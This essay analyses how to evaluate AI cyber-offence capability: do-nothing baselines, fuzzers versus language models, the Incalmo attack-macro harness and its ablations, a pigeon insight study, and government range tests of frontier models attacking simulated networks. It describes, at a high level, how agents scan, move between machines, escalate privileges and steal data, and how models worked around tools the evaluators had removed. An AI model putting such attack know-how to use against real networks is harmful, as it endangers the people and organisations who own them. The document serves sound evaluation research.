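An agent that does nothing can still score well on a benchmark. In τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, an agent talks to a simulated customer and updates a company's database within the company's rules. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counts these tasks as solved if the database stays unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that an agent that returns empty replies passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%. The empty replies passed only 6% of the retail tasks. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues later counted 5 of 115 retail tasks (about 4%) that an agent passes by doing nothing.

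The correct result for these airline tasks is an unchanged database. An agent that looks up the ticket, understands the rule and refuses will produce that result, but so will an agent that has crashed. To distinguish them, an evaluator could pair each impossible request with a nearly identical one that the rules allow. A do-nothing agent would then fail the allowed request in each pair, while still passing the impossible one.

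The do-nothing agent exposes a weak definition of success, and cyber tests can have this weakness too. Zhu, Jin and colleagues examined CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, and found that one check credited an attack if a certain instruction appeared in the database's log, whether or not the database had carried it out. This check alone inflated scores by 32.5%. Another check rewarded contact with a forbidden server that the agents could reach without attacking anything, and success rates fell by 10% after the researchers fixed this.

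Some newer benchmarks include such baselines from the start. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had agents take part in ten psychology experiments through a web browser. It also tested a program that pressed a random valid key on each trial, running it 100 times. The program finished every session and scored 1.000 for completion, while the best of the four main models scored 0.936. But it scored only 0.159 on accuracy, against an average of 0.345 for the models, counting only sessions with enough data to judge. It scored 0.184 on showing the response patterns typical of people, against 0.490 for the models. The baseline shows that completion is no evidence of ability in these tasks, and that the other two scores reflect more than random key presses.

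*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) uses two reference agents. One acts at random, without learning or memory, and the other has direct access to the program that runs each environment. The second sets a ceiling for prediction tasks but not for planning tasks, because its search method is not always optimal.

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tests an agent on designing experiments to measure a material's thermal properties, using a simulator that may be wrong. The researchers first wrote scripts that represented different ways of working. One was given the true answer, one followed a careful procedure, several took a tempting shortcut and one accepted the simulator's best fit. The researchers ran models only after confirming that the scores ranked these scripts in the intended order. This check is stricter than running a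 random agent, because a model's high score is more likely to come from a shortcut than from luck.

### Conventional automation in cyber work

Cyber evaluations need strong no-model baselines because security specialists have already automated much of the work. Scanners list the machines on a network and their known flaws. Attack-automation programs, such as the Caldera baseline used in tests of the Incalmo system, carry out prepared steps. A fuzzer feeds a program many varied inputs until one makes it crash or malfunction. A random or do-nothing agent would fail at most of these tasks, so comparing a model only with such an agent would exaggerate what the model adds.

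The AI Cyber Challenge provides the most detailed comparison with conventional tools. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran it with a partner agency from 2023 to 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help in widely used C and Java software. In the final, the systems searched 54 million lines of code, by DARPA's count. To prove that a flaw existed, a system had to supply an input that triggered it. Finding and triggering a flaw is an early stage of many attacks, but it falls far short of breaking into a network.

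After the competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), a group that includes organisers and competitors, measured how many of the 63 planted flaws ordinary fuzzers could find without a language model (*SoK*). The fuzzers found 34: 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java programs often expect inputs with a strict structure, which random variation rarely produces. The organisers had also made many of the C flaws easy to trigger, to test repair instead of discovery.

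The fuzzers in this baseline had an advantage because the researchers ran them only on the parts of the software that led to a planted flaw, while the competing systems had to find those parts themselves. The researchers ran the fuzzers for up to six hours each and combined the results of three runs. A longer search or better starting inputs might still have found more.

Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzers had missed, and together they found 22. That left seven that neither the fuzzers nor any system found. Zhang, Park and colleagues credit most of the improvement to language models, which seem to have helped in three situations:

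- Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in challenges that showed the system a recent change to the code. A model could read the change and write an input aimed at it.
- Some flaws were reachable only through a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form. Models could work out the format from the source code.
- Others lay behind a condition that gives a fuzzer no sign of getting closer, such as a text pattern or a layer of compression. Models could work backwards from the condition to an input that met it.

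The evidence for this attribution is good but indirect. Three of the systems were mostly basic fuzzing plus components based on language models, and all three found flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. Two others had conventional tools for steering a fuzzer towards chosen code, yet in the challenges with a recent change they found nothing that systems without those tools had missed. But nobody ran an ablation, a test that removes one component, in this case the language models, and measures how performance changes. Zhang, Park and colleagues list this as a limitation.

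The teams' own records are less consistent. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's description of its system, traces the 118 verified proofs of flaws to the parts that submitted them. The fuzzer supplied with each project accounts for 49.2%, and the sample inputs supplied with the challenges account for another 7.6%. Two components of the main search engine that relied on language models during the competition account for 6.8% and 5.9%. Most of the rest came from separate parts of the system that specialised in C or Java. The fourth-placed team, All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain, reports that its language-model strategies found nearly all of its proofs. Its paper of the same name (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) gives the system's total as 28 flaws, six of them previously unknown.

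These two accounts are compatible, because the fourth-placed team had built 23 strategies around language models and used only basic fuzzing. A component's share of the credit depends on what the team built and which part reached a flaw first, so it is not an estimate of what would happen without the model. The winning team observed that one component's discoveries often helped another, including the ordinary fuzzer, find something later, so without the models it might have lost more than the 13% or so credited to them. It might also have lost less, if the fuzzer would have reached the same flaws with more time.

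The final ranking is even weaker evidence about the models. The winners scored 392.8 points and the runners-up 219.4, but Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability, since several systems broke down partway through. They estimate that a system that reliably combined ordinary fuzzing with simple repair agents would have finished in the top three. Those repair agents used language models, so the estimate doesn't show how a system without a model would have done in the whole competition.

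### What a low baseline leaves open

If every substitute fails and the model succeeds, the evaluator knows that these substitutes were not enough, although a better script might have been. A weaker model in the same harness can serve as another substitute, much as GPT-5.6 Sol did for the newer models on the Zero Energy range.

Even a strong set of baselines shows only that the model is needed. In the freight range, a model would easily beat a random agent if it went to the backup machine because the machine's name contained "payroll", or if it remembered a published solution. Neither way of choosing would carry over to a new network.

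A model can also be needed for work that requires no reasoning. In ComtradeBench at level L2, the model handles the duplicates itself and scores zero if it fails, so the result depends on the model. But the L0 harness produced perfect records on the same task by following fixed rules, so a high score at L2 shows that the model reliably does what a short program could do.

One pattern in the L2 runs looks more like reasoning. GPT-4o began each run of the duplicates task by asking for page 0, although the service numbered its pages from 1. The service rejected the request but marked the error as retryable. In 14 of 30 runs the model eventually asked for page 1 instead, and it then completed the task every time. In the other 16 it repeated the identical request between four and nine times and submitted nothing useful. The harness did not make the change to page 1, and the model's score depended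 on it. Yet a script that adds one to the page number after a few rejections would recover in all 30 runs. That script would fail if the service labelled its pages with letters, while a model that had understood the error could still look for the right label.

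## Macros, tools and ready-made attack steps

Many harnesses give the model ready-made attack steps and let it choose among them. To judge what the model adds, an evaluator has to separate having the steps from combining them, as a 1984 experiment on pigeons did.

### Pigeons with a box and a banana

In 1917 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described a chimpanzee that jumped in vain for a hanging banana, paced about, then suddenly moved a crate near it and reached it by leaping from the crate. Köhler took this as a sign of insight, but nobody knew much of what the chimpanzees had already learned about boxes. In *'Insight' in the pigeon*, Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) gave pigeons a small version of the problem and controlled what each bird had learned.

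The researchers trained some birds to push a box towards a green spot, with no banana present. Separately, they trained the same birds to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana hanging above it. They also left each bird alone with the banana out of reach until it stopped jumping and flying at it. In the main test, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood elsewhere, and there was no green spot.

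| What the birds had learned | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To push towards a target, and to climb and peck | 4 | All solved the problem, three of them in under two minutes; bright filming lights disrupted the fourth, which took 24 minutes |
| The same, but without learning to stop jumping and flying at the banana | 1 | Jumped and flew at it for several minutes, then solved the problem after about 7 minutes |
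| To climb and peck, and to push without a target | 2 | Pushed the box about aimlessly; after 14 minutes one stopped in the right place and climbed up |
| To climb and peck | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| To peck | 2 | Did not climb up to the banana, even though the box was already underneath it |

Nobody had rewarded these birds for pushing the box towards the banana, so those that solved the problem must have combined their skills in a new way. The results from the other groups show which skills the solution required. If the experimenters had tested only untrained pigeons, a failure could have meant either that the birds lacked the skills or that they could not combine them. *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (Epstein, 1987) later described a bird that combined four skills, including opening a door to reach the box.

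Combining skills may take very little understanding. Epstein and colleagues suggest that pushing the box under the banana recreated the scene in which the bird had learned to climb and peck, so one step cued the next. They could not fully explain why the birds pushed the box towards the banana.

Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, repeated the basic result and then offered birds two boxes, one with a flat top and one with a funnel and blunt spikes on top, so that a bird could not stand on it. The birds had learned to push both equally well. One pigeon, which had solved the problem with a single box, moved both boxes and never reached the banana. Another reached it in all three tests, but in the second it moved the useless box 302 cm and the useful one 183 cm. With the useful box alone, it needed 24 seconds. Further training showed that this bird could tell the boxes apart.

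The result comes from only two birds, and their training had never required them to stand on either box, so they had to judge the boxes by appearance. Still, it suggests that an animal can combine its skills without understanding why an object is useful.

### Incalmo's five tasks

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built Incalmo, a harness that supplies the parts of a network attack ready-made. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (*Incalmo*, 2025) tested it on 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines. The goal was to steal data in ten of the networks and to take full control of key machines in the other thirty. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4 with Incalmo and, for comparison, with an ordinary shell and instructions they had written with a security specialist. The agent had five attempts of up to 75 minutes at each network with each harness.

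A network counted as a success if the agent obtained at least one key asset, meaning a target file or machine, in at least one attempt. By this generous measure, Sonnet 4 succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks with Incalmo and in 3 with the shell. The gap is also large on stricter measures. The model succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks with Incalmo and on none with the shell. It obtained at least half of the key assets in 21 networks with Incalmo, and never more than 24% of them with the shell.

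Within Incalmo, the model writes short programs that call on five high-level tasks.

| Task | What the model specifies | What fixed code does |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Where to scan from and which part of the network to scan | Runs standard scanners and records the machines, services and known flaws |
| Find information | Which machine to search | Looks in the usual folders for valuable data and passwords |
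| Move to another machine | The target | Looks up a suitable attack in a library and carries it out |
| Escalate privilege | The machine | Looks up and carries out an attack that gives fuller control |
| Exfiltrate data | The machine that holds the data | Finds the shortest route out of the network and copies the data along it |

These are macros, like "move to this host" in the freight company example. Singer and colleagues call the code that runs them "agents", but it contains no language model and always carries out the same request in the same way under the same conditions.

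Incalmo also helps the model plan. One service keeps a structured record of everything found so far, so the model doesn't have to search through pages of old output. Another, the attack graph service, uses that record to work out which machines can reach which others and what flaws they have. It then searches the possible routes and suggests what to attack next. The macro for moving between machines also uses this service.

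The model still has some choices to make. In a network based on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, Sonnet 4 scanned for targets and had Incalmo break into one of the web servers, which turned out to be a dead end. It then chose another web server, found database passwords there, and used them to take the data. The model chose this order and recovered from the dead end, but with five tasks available and only a few machines in view, it had little else to try.

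A short menu also rules out many mistakes. Singer and colleagues found that, in runs with the shell, 47–90% of the agent's tasks were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and network. The agent tried to guess passwords, for example, or attacked services with no usable flaw. A model using Incalmo can still pick the wrong machine, but it has far fewer ways to waste time. The macros therefore do some of the planning as well as the execution.

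### Taking Incalmo apart

The researchers then changed the system piece by piece on ten of the networks, starting with the model. Ten models, from small ones such as Claude Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each succeeded in 6 to 9 of these networks. Taken together, the smaller models with Incalmo succeeded in nine networks, while the larger models with a shell succeeded in two.

When very different models get similar results, the harness probably accounts for much of their performance, as it did for the tied scores on ComtradeBench. The models still behaved differently. In one run, Haiku 3.5 broke into all 15 outward-facing web servers twice and wasted 35 minutes. Some models stopped after obtaining one asset, although the attack graph service could have shown them routes to more. A measure that counts a model as successful if it obtains one asset in one of five attempts hides most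 of these differences.

Next, Singer and colleagues replaced the five tasks with 19 smaller actions, such as reading a file or exploiting one particular flaw. These mirrored the library that the macros draw on, and the models could still consult both planning services. No model succeeded in any network. The models only had to choose and combine ready-made actions, so much of the macros' value seems to lie in assembling small actions into a complete stage. The restrictions may also have made the harness awkward to use, since Sonnet 4 had succeeded in two of the same networks with only a shell.

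In another version the models kept the five tasks but lost access to the planning services. They succeeded in one to five fewer networks, depending on the model. Because the macros still used the services internally, this drop probably understates how much the services contribute.

Finally, the researchers replaced the fixed code behind the tasks with language models. Sonnet 3.5 planned the attack, and other copies of Sonnet 3.5 carried out each task with ordinary commands. This version failed in all three networks tested. But when a model carried out only one type of task and fixed code did the rest, the system often succeeded. For example, when a model handled only movement between machines, the system obtained key assets in all three networks.

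Small error rates can produce this pattern because they compound. If each of five tasks independently succeeded 70% of the time, the whole chain would succeed only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The researchers also limited the all-model version to ten interactions per task to control costs, and some tasks might have succeeded with more. The all-model version's failure shows that Sonnet 3.5 couldn't do the whole job under these conditions, but not that it lacked any one of the skills.

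### The missing scripted planner

A language model did the planning in every version of Incalmo. Singer and colleagues also tested Caldera, which has no language model. This widely used program from the research organisation MITRE has a library of more than 1,000 attack actions and several conventional strategies for choosing among them. It succeeded in none of the ten networks and frequently attacked the machine it was running on.

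Caldera did not have Incalmo's macros, so the comparison changes both the planner and the available steps. It therefore doesn't show that the attacks need a language model to plan them.

| Planner | Low-level actions | Incalmo's macros |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 2 of 10 networks (Sonnet 4 with a shell) | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| Conventional program | 0 of 10 (Caldera) | Not tested |

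Incalmo lacks a no-model baseline, in which a script would choose among the same macros with the same planning services. The increase from 2 networks to as many as 9 therefore shows how much the macros help a model, but not how much the model adds beyond what a script could achieve with them.

The closest substitute is a separate project by some of the same researchers. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for testing decoys, such as fake machines and passwords, meant to mislead intruders. Its simulated attackers have an attack graph service and five high-level actions that match Incalmo's almost exactly, and scripts choose which actions they take.

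One of the scripts carries out a depth-first search, which follows each new lead as far as it goes before returning to older ones:

1. Break into a machine and search it.
2. Copy out any valuable data.
3. Put any newly discovered targets at the top of a list.
4. Attack whatever is now at the top, and repeat.

The script contains no details of any particular network. When the defenders used no decoys, it achieved every goal in four of five networks and an average of 66% of the goals in the fifth, over three trials. The four included a version of the Equifax network, where the script had to take data from all 48 databases, and a 45-machine network based on the breach of Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company. In the same project, a language model that issued shell commands took data in only 2 of 10 trials without decoys.

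This is good indirect evidence that a simple rule can plan such attacks once somebody has built the macros. Perry's actions run on Caldera's own code, so Caldera's prepared steps were good enough when a script called them in larger units. Caldera may therefore have failed on the Incalmo networks because it had to choose among so many small actions.

The Perry results still don't complete the table, because Perry is a separate implementation with its own versions of the networks, and the researchers did not run its scripts on Incalmo's 40 networks. Thirty of those 40 require full control of key machines, but the published description of the depth-first script includes no step for escalating privilege. Another Perry script has that step and achieved between 33% and 100% of its goals, depending on the network.

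A script might do better than the models in some cases. The three networks that Sonnet 4 with Incalmo failed on required a second scan from inside, because some vulnerable machines were not visible from outside. According to Singer and colleagues, the system seemed not to understand that scans from different places can give different results. A script could scan again from every machine it took over without needing to understand why.

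If a scripted planner succeeded in about 37 of the 40 networks, Incalmo's main result would reflect a powerful toolkit that almost any planner could use. If it succeeded in far fewer, evaluators could study the networks where only the models succeeded to find out which choices made the difference.

### Networks that the toolkit was not built for

A toolkit may also be unusually well suited to the networks its builders test it on. In June 2025, Anthropic described an earlier round of tests, in which models using Incalmo fully compromised five of ten networks and partly compromised four. Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that attacks on real networks would need new tools. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

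The later paper added 30 networks whose layouts were generated by a program. Success on these shows that Incalmo can handle more than the ten hand-designed ones. But a new layout does not require a new kind of attack step. All the networks have known flaws, and Incalmo's macros work by looking them up in a library.

Singer and colleagues propose holding back some future networks, because models may train on the published ones. Held-out networks could also test transfer, preferably if people who had not worked on the macros designed them. Some could test planning by using unfamiliar layouts that need only the existing macros. A scripted planner should attempt these too.

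Others could provide macros for every stage of the attack except one, and give the agent a shell to complete that stage itself. A script that only calls macros would stop at the missing stage, like the pigeons that could climb but had never learned to push, and so would a model that could only pick from a menu. A model that completed the stage and then went back to using the macros would have shown both a technical skill and an ability to fit that skill into a plan.

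The order of events could also be misleading. In the Equifax network, finding passwords on a server leads to the data. In a held-out network, similar passwords could lead nowhere, while a scan from inside the network revealed the real route. A planner that had learned to use any password it found would keep trying them, but one that took account of the results would try something else.

### How the work moved from toolkit to model

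In January 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of three agents on the Equifax network. Two used Sonnet 3.5, one with ordinary tools and the other with Incalmo. The third used the newer Sonnet 4.5 with ordinary tools.

| Phase | Sonnet 3.5, ordinary tools | Sonnet 3.5, Incalmo | Sonnet 4.5, ordinary tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Explored its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted and gave up | Called the scan macro, which found the servers in seconds | Scanned the servers in about two minutes and recognised the software |
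| Identifying a flaw | Not reached | The toolkit did this | Recalled a known flaw in that software |
| Breaking in | Not reached | Made one call, and the toolkit carried out the attack | Constructed a working attack |
| Taking the data | Not reached | Used macros to find 48 logins and take all 48 database files | Found login details, reached the databases through the web server and took at least two files |

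Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo and Sonnet 4.5 without it both stole data from the databases, so a results sheet might record the same success for both. But Incalmo identified the flaw, selected the attack and carried it out for Sonnet 3.5, while Sonnet 4.5 did all of this itself and also found a way through the web server to machines it could not reach directly.

However, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only 2 of 5 trials on this network, and it made no meaningful progress without the toolkit on 5 of the 9 networks tested. Its successful attack also reproduced a well-documented one from 2017, so it is better evidence that the model can use known attacks than that it can invent new ones. Sonnet 4.5 is a 2025 model, and models released in 2026 have completed entire ranges without macros.

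Anthropic suggests that Sonnet 3.5 already had the strategic reasoning for the attack but lacked the technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems independently. The evidence that it had the strategic reasoning is weak. With ordinary tools, Sonnet 3.5 never tried to scan the target network, which is the obvious first move and takes little technical skill. With Incalmo, it could choose from five tasks, one of them called "Scan". The task names and the small number of sensible ways to order the tasks may have supplied much of the strategy.

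An evaluator could check this by borrowing the idea of Cook and Fowler's second box and adding several decoy macros to the menu. The decoys would work properly and have equally professional descriptions, but do nothing to advance the goal. One might produce a detailed inventory of the agent's own machine, which is roughly where Sonnet 3.5 got stuck. A model that understood what each step was for would mostly leave the decoys alone, while one working its way through the menu would use them as readily as the other macros, much as the pigeons pushed the box they couldn't stand on.

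### Better tools and better planning

Tools help more with some kinds of task than with others. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a harness called PentestGPT v2 and measured how performance changed as they added its components one at a time. They used GPT-5.2 throughout and tested it on 104 CTF-style web puzzles, 13 separate machines, and a network of five machines.

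| Harness | Web puzzles solved | Machines fully controlled (of 13) | Network machines compromised (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Plus tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Plus planner | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Plus memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer contains 38 security tools that reject badly formed requests and return tidy results. It also includes ready-made sequences of steps and searchable documentation. Adding the tool layer raised the score on the web puzzles by 14 percentage points but did not improve results on the five-machine network. The agent improved there only after the researchers added the planner and the memory.

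Deng and colleagues found a similar difference when they analyzed 200 failed runs by five older systems. They attributed 42% of the failures to missing tools or knowledge and the other 58% to problems such as forgetting a password found earlier or persisting too long with one line of attack. The first kind was more common in short tasks and the second in long ones.

The planner deserves a closer look, because it is part of the harness too. For each possible line of attack, it calculates a difficulty index:

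TDI = 0.3Ĥ + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

Ĥ is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, scaled from 0 to 1 across the options. E is the strength of the evidence gathered so far, C is the share of the model's input limit already in use, and S is the success rate of earlier attempts on that line. The harness has the agent gather more information if the index is above 0.6 and attack if it is below 0.3. The model chooses between the two only when the index is between those values. If the index stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the harness abandons that line.

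The planner therefore takes over some decisions about when to persist and when to change course, and someone reading the finished run might credit those decisions to the model. The memory component stores passwords and other findings outside the model's input and supplies them again when they become relevant. Together, the planner and memory component raised the result on the network from two machines to four, so the harness helped assemble the attack as well as supplying its parts.

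This seems to conflict with the Incalmo results, where models made no progress without the high-level tasks, but the two studies used different models and different kinds of tools. GPT-5.2 is newer than any model Singer and colleagues tested and may need less help with execution. Incalmo's macros carry out whole stages of an attack and use a route-finding service, while most of Deng and colleagues' tool layer makes individual tools more reliable.

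The order of the additions also matters. The tool layer made no difference to the network result when the agent had no planner, but removing it from the complete system might still worsen the result, because a planner depends on steps that work. The experiment used only one network, and each change in the result there was a difference of one machine. It supports the claim that better tools alone were not enough for that network, but not the stronger claim that tools don't matter in multi-machine attacks.

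### Written procedures

A harness can also describe an attack step and leave the model to carry it out. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Hugglestone and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 180 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent attempted 15 CTF challenges three times in each of four conditions, which used the same tools and differed only in the amount of written guidance.

The agent succeeded in 77.8% of runs with almost no guidance, 82.2% with lessons from earlier attempts, 84.4% with step-by-step templates for different types of flaw, and 86.7% with all the material combined. The last figure is 8.9 percentage points higher than the first, or four more successes in 45 runs. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from −6.8 to +24.6 points, so the data are compatible with slight harm, no effect or a substantial benefit.

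Chacko and colleagues suggest that the tools' precise, immediate feedback had already corrected the agent's mistakes, leaving little for the guidance to improve. This remains a hypothesis because they did not vary the feedback. They also acknowledge a possible ceiling effect, because an agent that already succeeds in more than three-quarters of runs has little room to improve. Harder challenges would help separate these explanations.

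More guidance may sometimes reduce an agent's success. One challenge required the agent to extract a secret from small differences in a program's response time. The agent failed all three attempts with almost no guidance, succeeded in two with the templates, and succeeded in only one with all the guidance. The lessons from earlier attempts had apparently led it to an unsuitable method. Three attempts per condition are too few to establish the effect, but the case shows how a written procedure differs from a macro. With a written procedure, the model still has to recognise when it applies and then carry it out.

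### When removing a tool removes very little

An ablation works only if it removes what the evaluator thinks it removes. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI institutes and agencies, in which evaluators gave two unnamed models two sets of CTF tasks. They then removed either the tool for running shell commands or the tool for running Python programs, but the instructions still said that both were available.

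Success rates fell slightly, and one model had more trouble than the other without the shell tool. In a statistical model of the whole exercise, removing individual tools had no significant effect. That result alone might suggest that neither tool mattered much.

The run records show why the effect was so small. The evaluators had removed the tools from the harness, but the shell and Python were still installed on the agent's machine, so the models used Python to run shell commands or used the shell to start Python. Removing a tool had therefore left the affordance in place, meaning anything in the harness or test environment that makes an action possible or easier for the agent.

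When the models had to work around the missing Python tool, the amount of text they processed on the easier set of tasks rose about 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. An evaluator who looked only at success rates would have missed this increase, and the models might have failed more tasks on a tighter budget.

The models, not the harness, found another way to run the command, which is a modest example of adapting. But the technique is common in programming, so it provides little evidence of how they would cope with a less familiar obstacle. Seah and colleagues recommend more disruptive tests, such as uninstalling Python completely or preventing it from running shell commands.

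## Starting access, privileges and a narrowed search

An agent's starting position can matter as much as its tools. An agent that starts with a foothold inside a network doesn't have to get in, and one that is given a description of a flaw doesn't have to find it. This help is easier to miss than a macro because the agent carries out every recorded step itself.

### The arithmetic of a head start

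Suppose an attack has three stages: getting into a network, reaching the right server and copying a file. An agent that reaches each stage completes it with probability 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 respectively. Its chance of completing the whole attack from the beginning is

0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.144,

or about 14%. If the evaluator gives the agent a foothold, the first number becomes 1 and the chance rises to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The score is five times as high, although the agent is no better at anything.

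Letting a model skip a stage that it completes with probability p multiplies its overall chance of success by 1/p, so a head start matters most when it removes the hardest stage. Skipping the last stage here would raise the score only from 14% to 16%. A head start can also hide a difference between models. A second model that gains initial access 80% of the time, and otherwise matches the first, would complete 58% of full attacks, but both models would score 72% if they started with a foothold.

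The stages of a real attack also affect one another. An agent that breaks in unaided may learn something useful on the way, but it will have less time left. An agent that starts with an employee's login may use it again later, in which case the login helps with more than the stage it replaces. Multiplying stage results may therefore give the wrong answer, so evaluators need to run the agent from different starting points.

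### Removing one privilege at a time

The control is a series of conditions, each of which removes one more privilege than the last and changes nothing else. For a harder version of the freight company range, the series might look like this.

| Rung | What the evaluator removes | What the agent must now do for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing. The agent has a foothold, a login, the source code of the company's booking system, a note on where its flaw lies and internet access, and nobody defends the network | Turn a known flaw into an attack and finish the job |
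| 2 | The note | Find the flaw in the code |
| 3 | The source code | Find the flaw by studying the running system |
| 4 | The login | Obtain credentials |
| 5 | The foothold | Get into the network from outside |
| 6 | Internet access | Manage without public tools and documentation |
| 7 | The absence of defenders | Avoid detection, or succeed despite a response |

For each rung, the evaluator should report how many runs reached each stage and how many completed it. In the three-stage example, only about 4 of 20 runs from outside would reach the second stage, which is too few to measure the agent's later skills. Another 20 runs from a foothold would measure them much better. The ladder therefore helps evaluators avoid both underrating and overrating a model.

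The order in which privileges are removed affects the results, because a login may be useless to an agent that cannot reach the login page. Removing each privilege separately from the full set is a useful check, and more informative than removing several together. For example, the top level of prior information in RangeFactory adds the target services, their flaws and the credentials together, so any of these could explain a higher score.

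The most relevant test sometimes gives the agent more than the lowest level of starting access. When AISI tested its own research platform, it found that an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data through a chain of five steps, which one model discovered for under £150. Anyone with an account could have started from the same place, so the account was part of the threat being tested rather than an unfair advantage.

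### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In early 2026, AISI published a study that tested seven models on multi-step attacks in two ranges AISI had built. The Last Ones is the 32-step company network described earlier, and Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes both ranges as small, undefended networks where the attacker has already gained initial access. Results on these ranges therefore correspond to the 72% in the example, not the 14%. The ranges had no active defenders and did not penalize agents for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore limited its conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

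In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps of The Last Ones, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI noted that it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the failure is little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. Starting the agent beyond the office network would have tested that ability directly.

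In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. GPT-5.5 also completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. With so few attempts, the rise on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but the first success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

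### Zero Energy's accidental foothold

Zero Energy, a simulated company with separate corporate, management and research networks, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, according to AISI. The agent had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research network. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth.

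The setup error that gave the agents a head start was in the range's router. According to AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, the error let an agent make its connections look as if they came from inside the network. The agent still had no login, but it could then contact the protected internal services and the domain controllers (the servers that manage logins and permissions) without first breaking in through the outward-facing machines.

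Thesis9 reports that AISI judged that the models had in effect started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. AISI did not estimate how often the models would have succeeded without that foothold. The next version of the range will test starts from outside the network separately from starts with a foothold.

The result is still strong evidence about the later stages. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least about 78% from that starting point. But the runs didn't measure how often GPT-6.2 Astra would get in from outside. If its chance of getting in were 0.2, as in the invented chain, it would complete only 20% of full attacks even if it never failed afterwards.

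The error also gave the models less help than a login in the instructions would have. AISI's description implies that the models had to disguise their connections to benefit from it, so they probably had to discover the weakness first. Real networks also contain such mistakes. One could reasonably count the discovery as part of the attack, although it replaced the entry stage that AISI wanted to measure.

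Several other conditions made the range easier. Its machines ran automated protection, but no security team watched or responded. Zorz adds that AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they worked badly in the virtual setup. On the other hand, the network was small and had no real users or old, neglected systems, so it had fewer weak points than most companies' networks.

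Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reached a more cautious conclusion, finding that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The accidental foothold may explain part of the difference, but so may the harness, the budget or a stricter definition of "fully hardened". In Irregular's separate tests of evading detection, the model succeeded in 52% of tasks, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy would not have revealed this weakness because nobody was trying to detect the model.

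AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which a model can reach by devising and carrying out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target. That seems right if an end-to-end attack can start from a foothold, which attackers often get by deceiving an employee or buying a stolen login, but if the attack has to include the break-in, the runs did not test that stage.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

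Another head start is knowing where to look, which was the central issue in a disagreement about Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model had found serious flaws in widely used software, including a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company that sells AI-assisted security work, replied that far cheaper models could do much of the same analysis.

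In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight models the flawed FreeBSD function, a short section of the program, with some context about the function's purpose and the source of its input. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model explained it fully, another explained part of it, and the weakest declared the code secure.

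These models had very little searching to do, whereas Mythos had to find the flawed functions in programs that contain a huge number of functions, nearly all of them sound. Searching a whole program also requires a model that rarely flags sound code. If a program has 10,000 functions and one flaw, a model that always recognises the flaw but raises a false alarm on 1% of sound functions will produce about 100 false alarms for its single discovery.

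After a reader raised this problem, Fort tested six of the models three times each on the original function and on the repaired version. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the original, but also in 12 of the 18 on the repaired version. Three models reported a flaw every time, so their answers did not distinguish the two versions. Only one model was right in all six of its runs. A repaired function closely resembles the flawed one, so false alarms should be less common on ordinary code, but even a far lower rate would produce an overwhelming number in a search of a large program.

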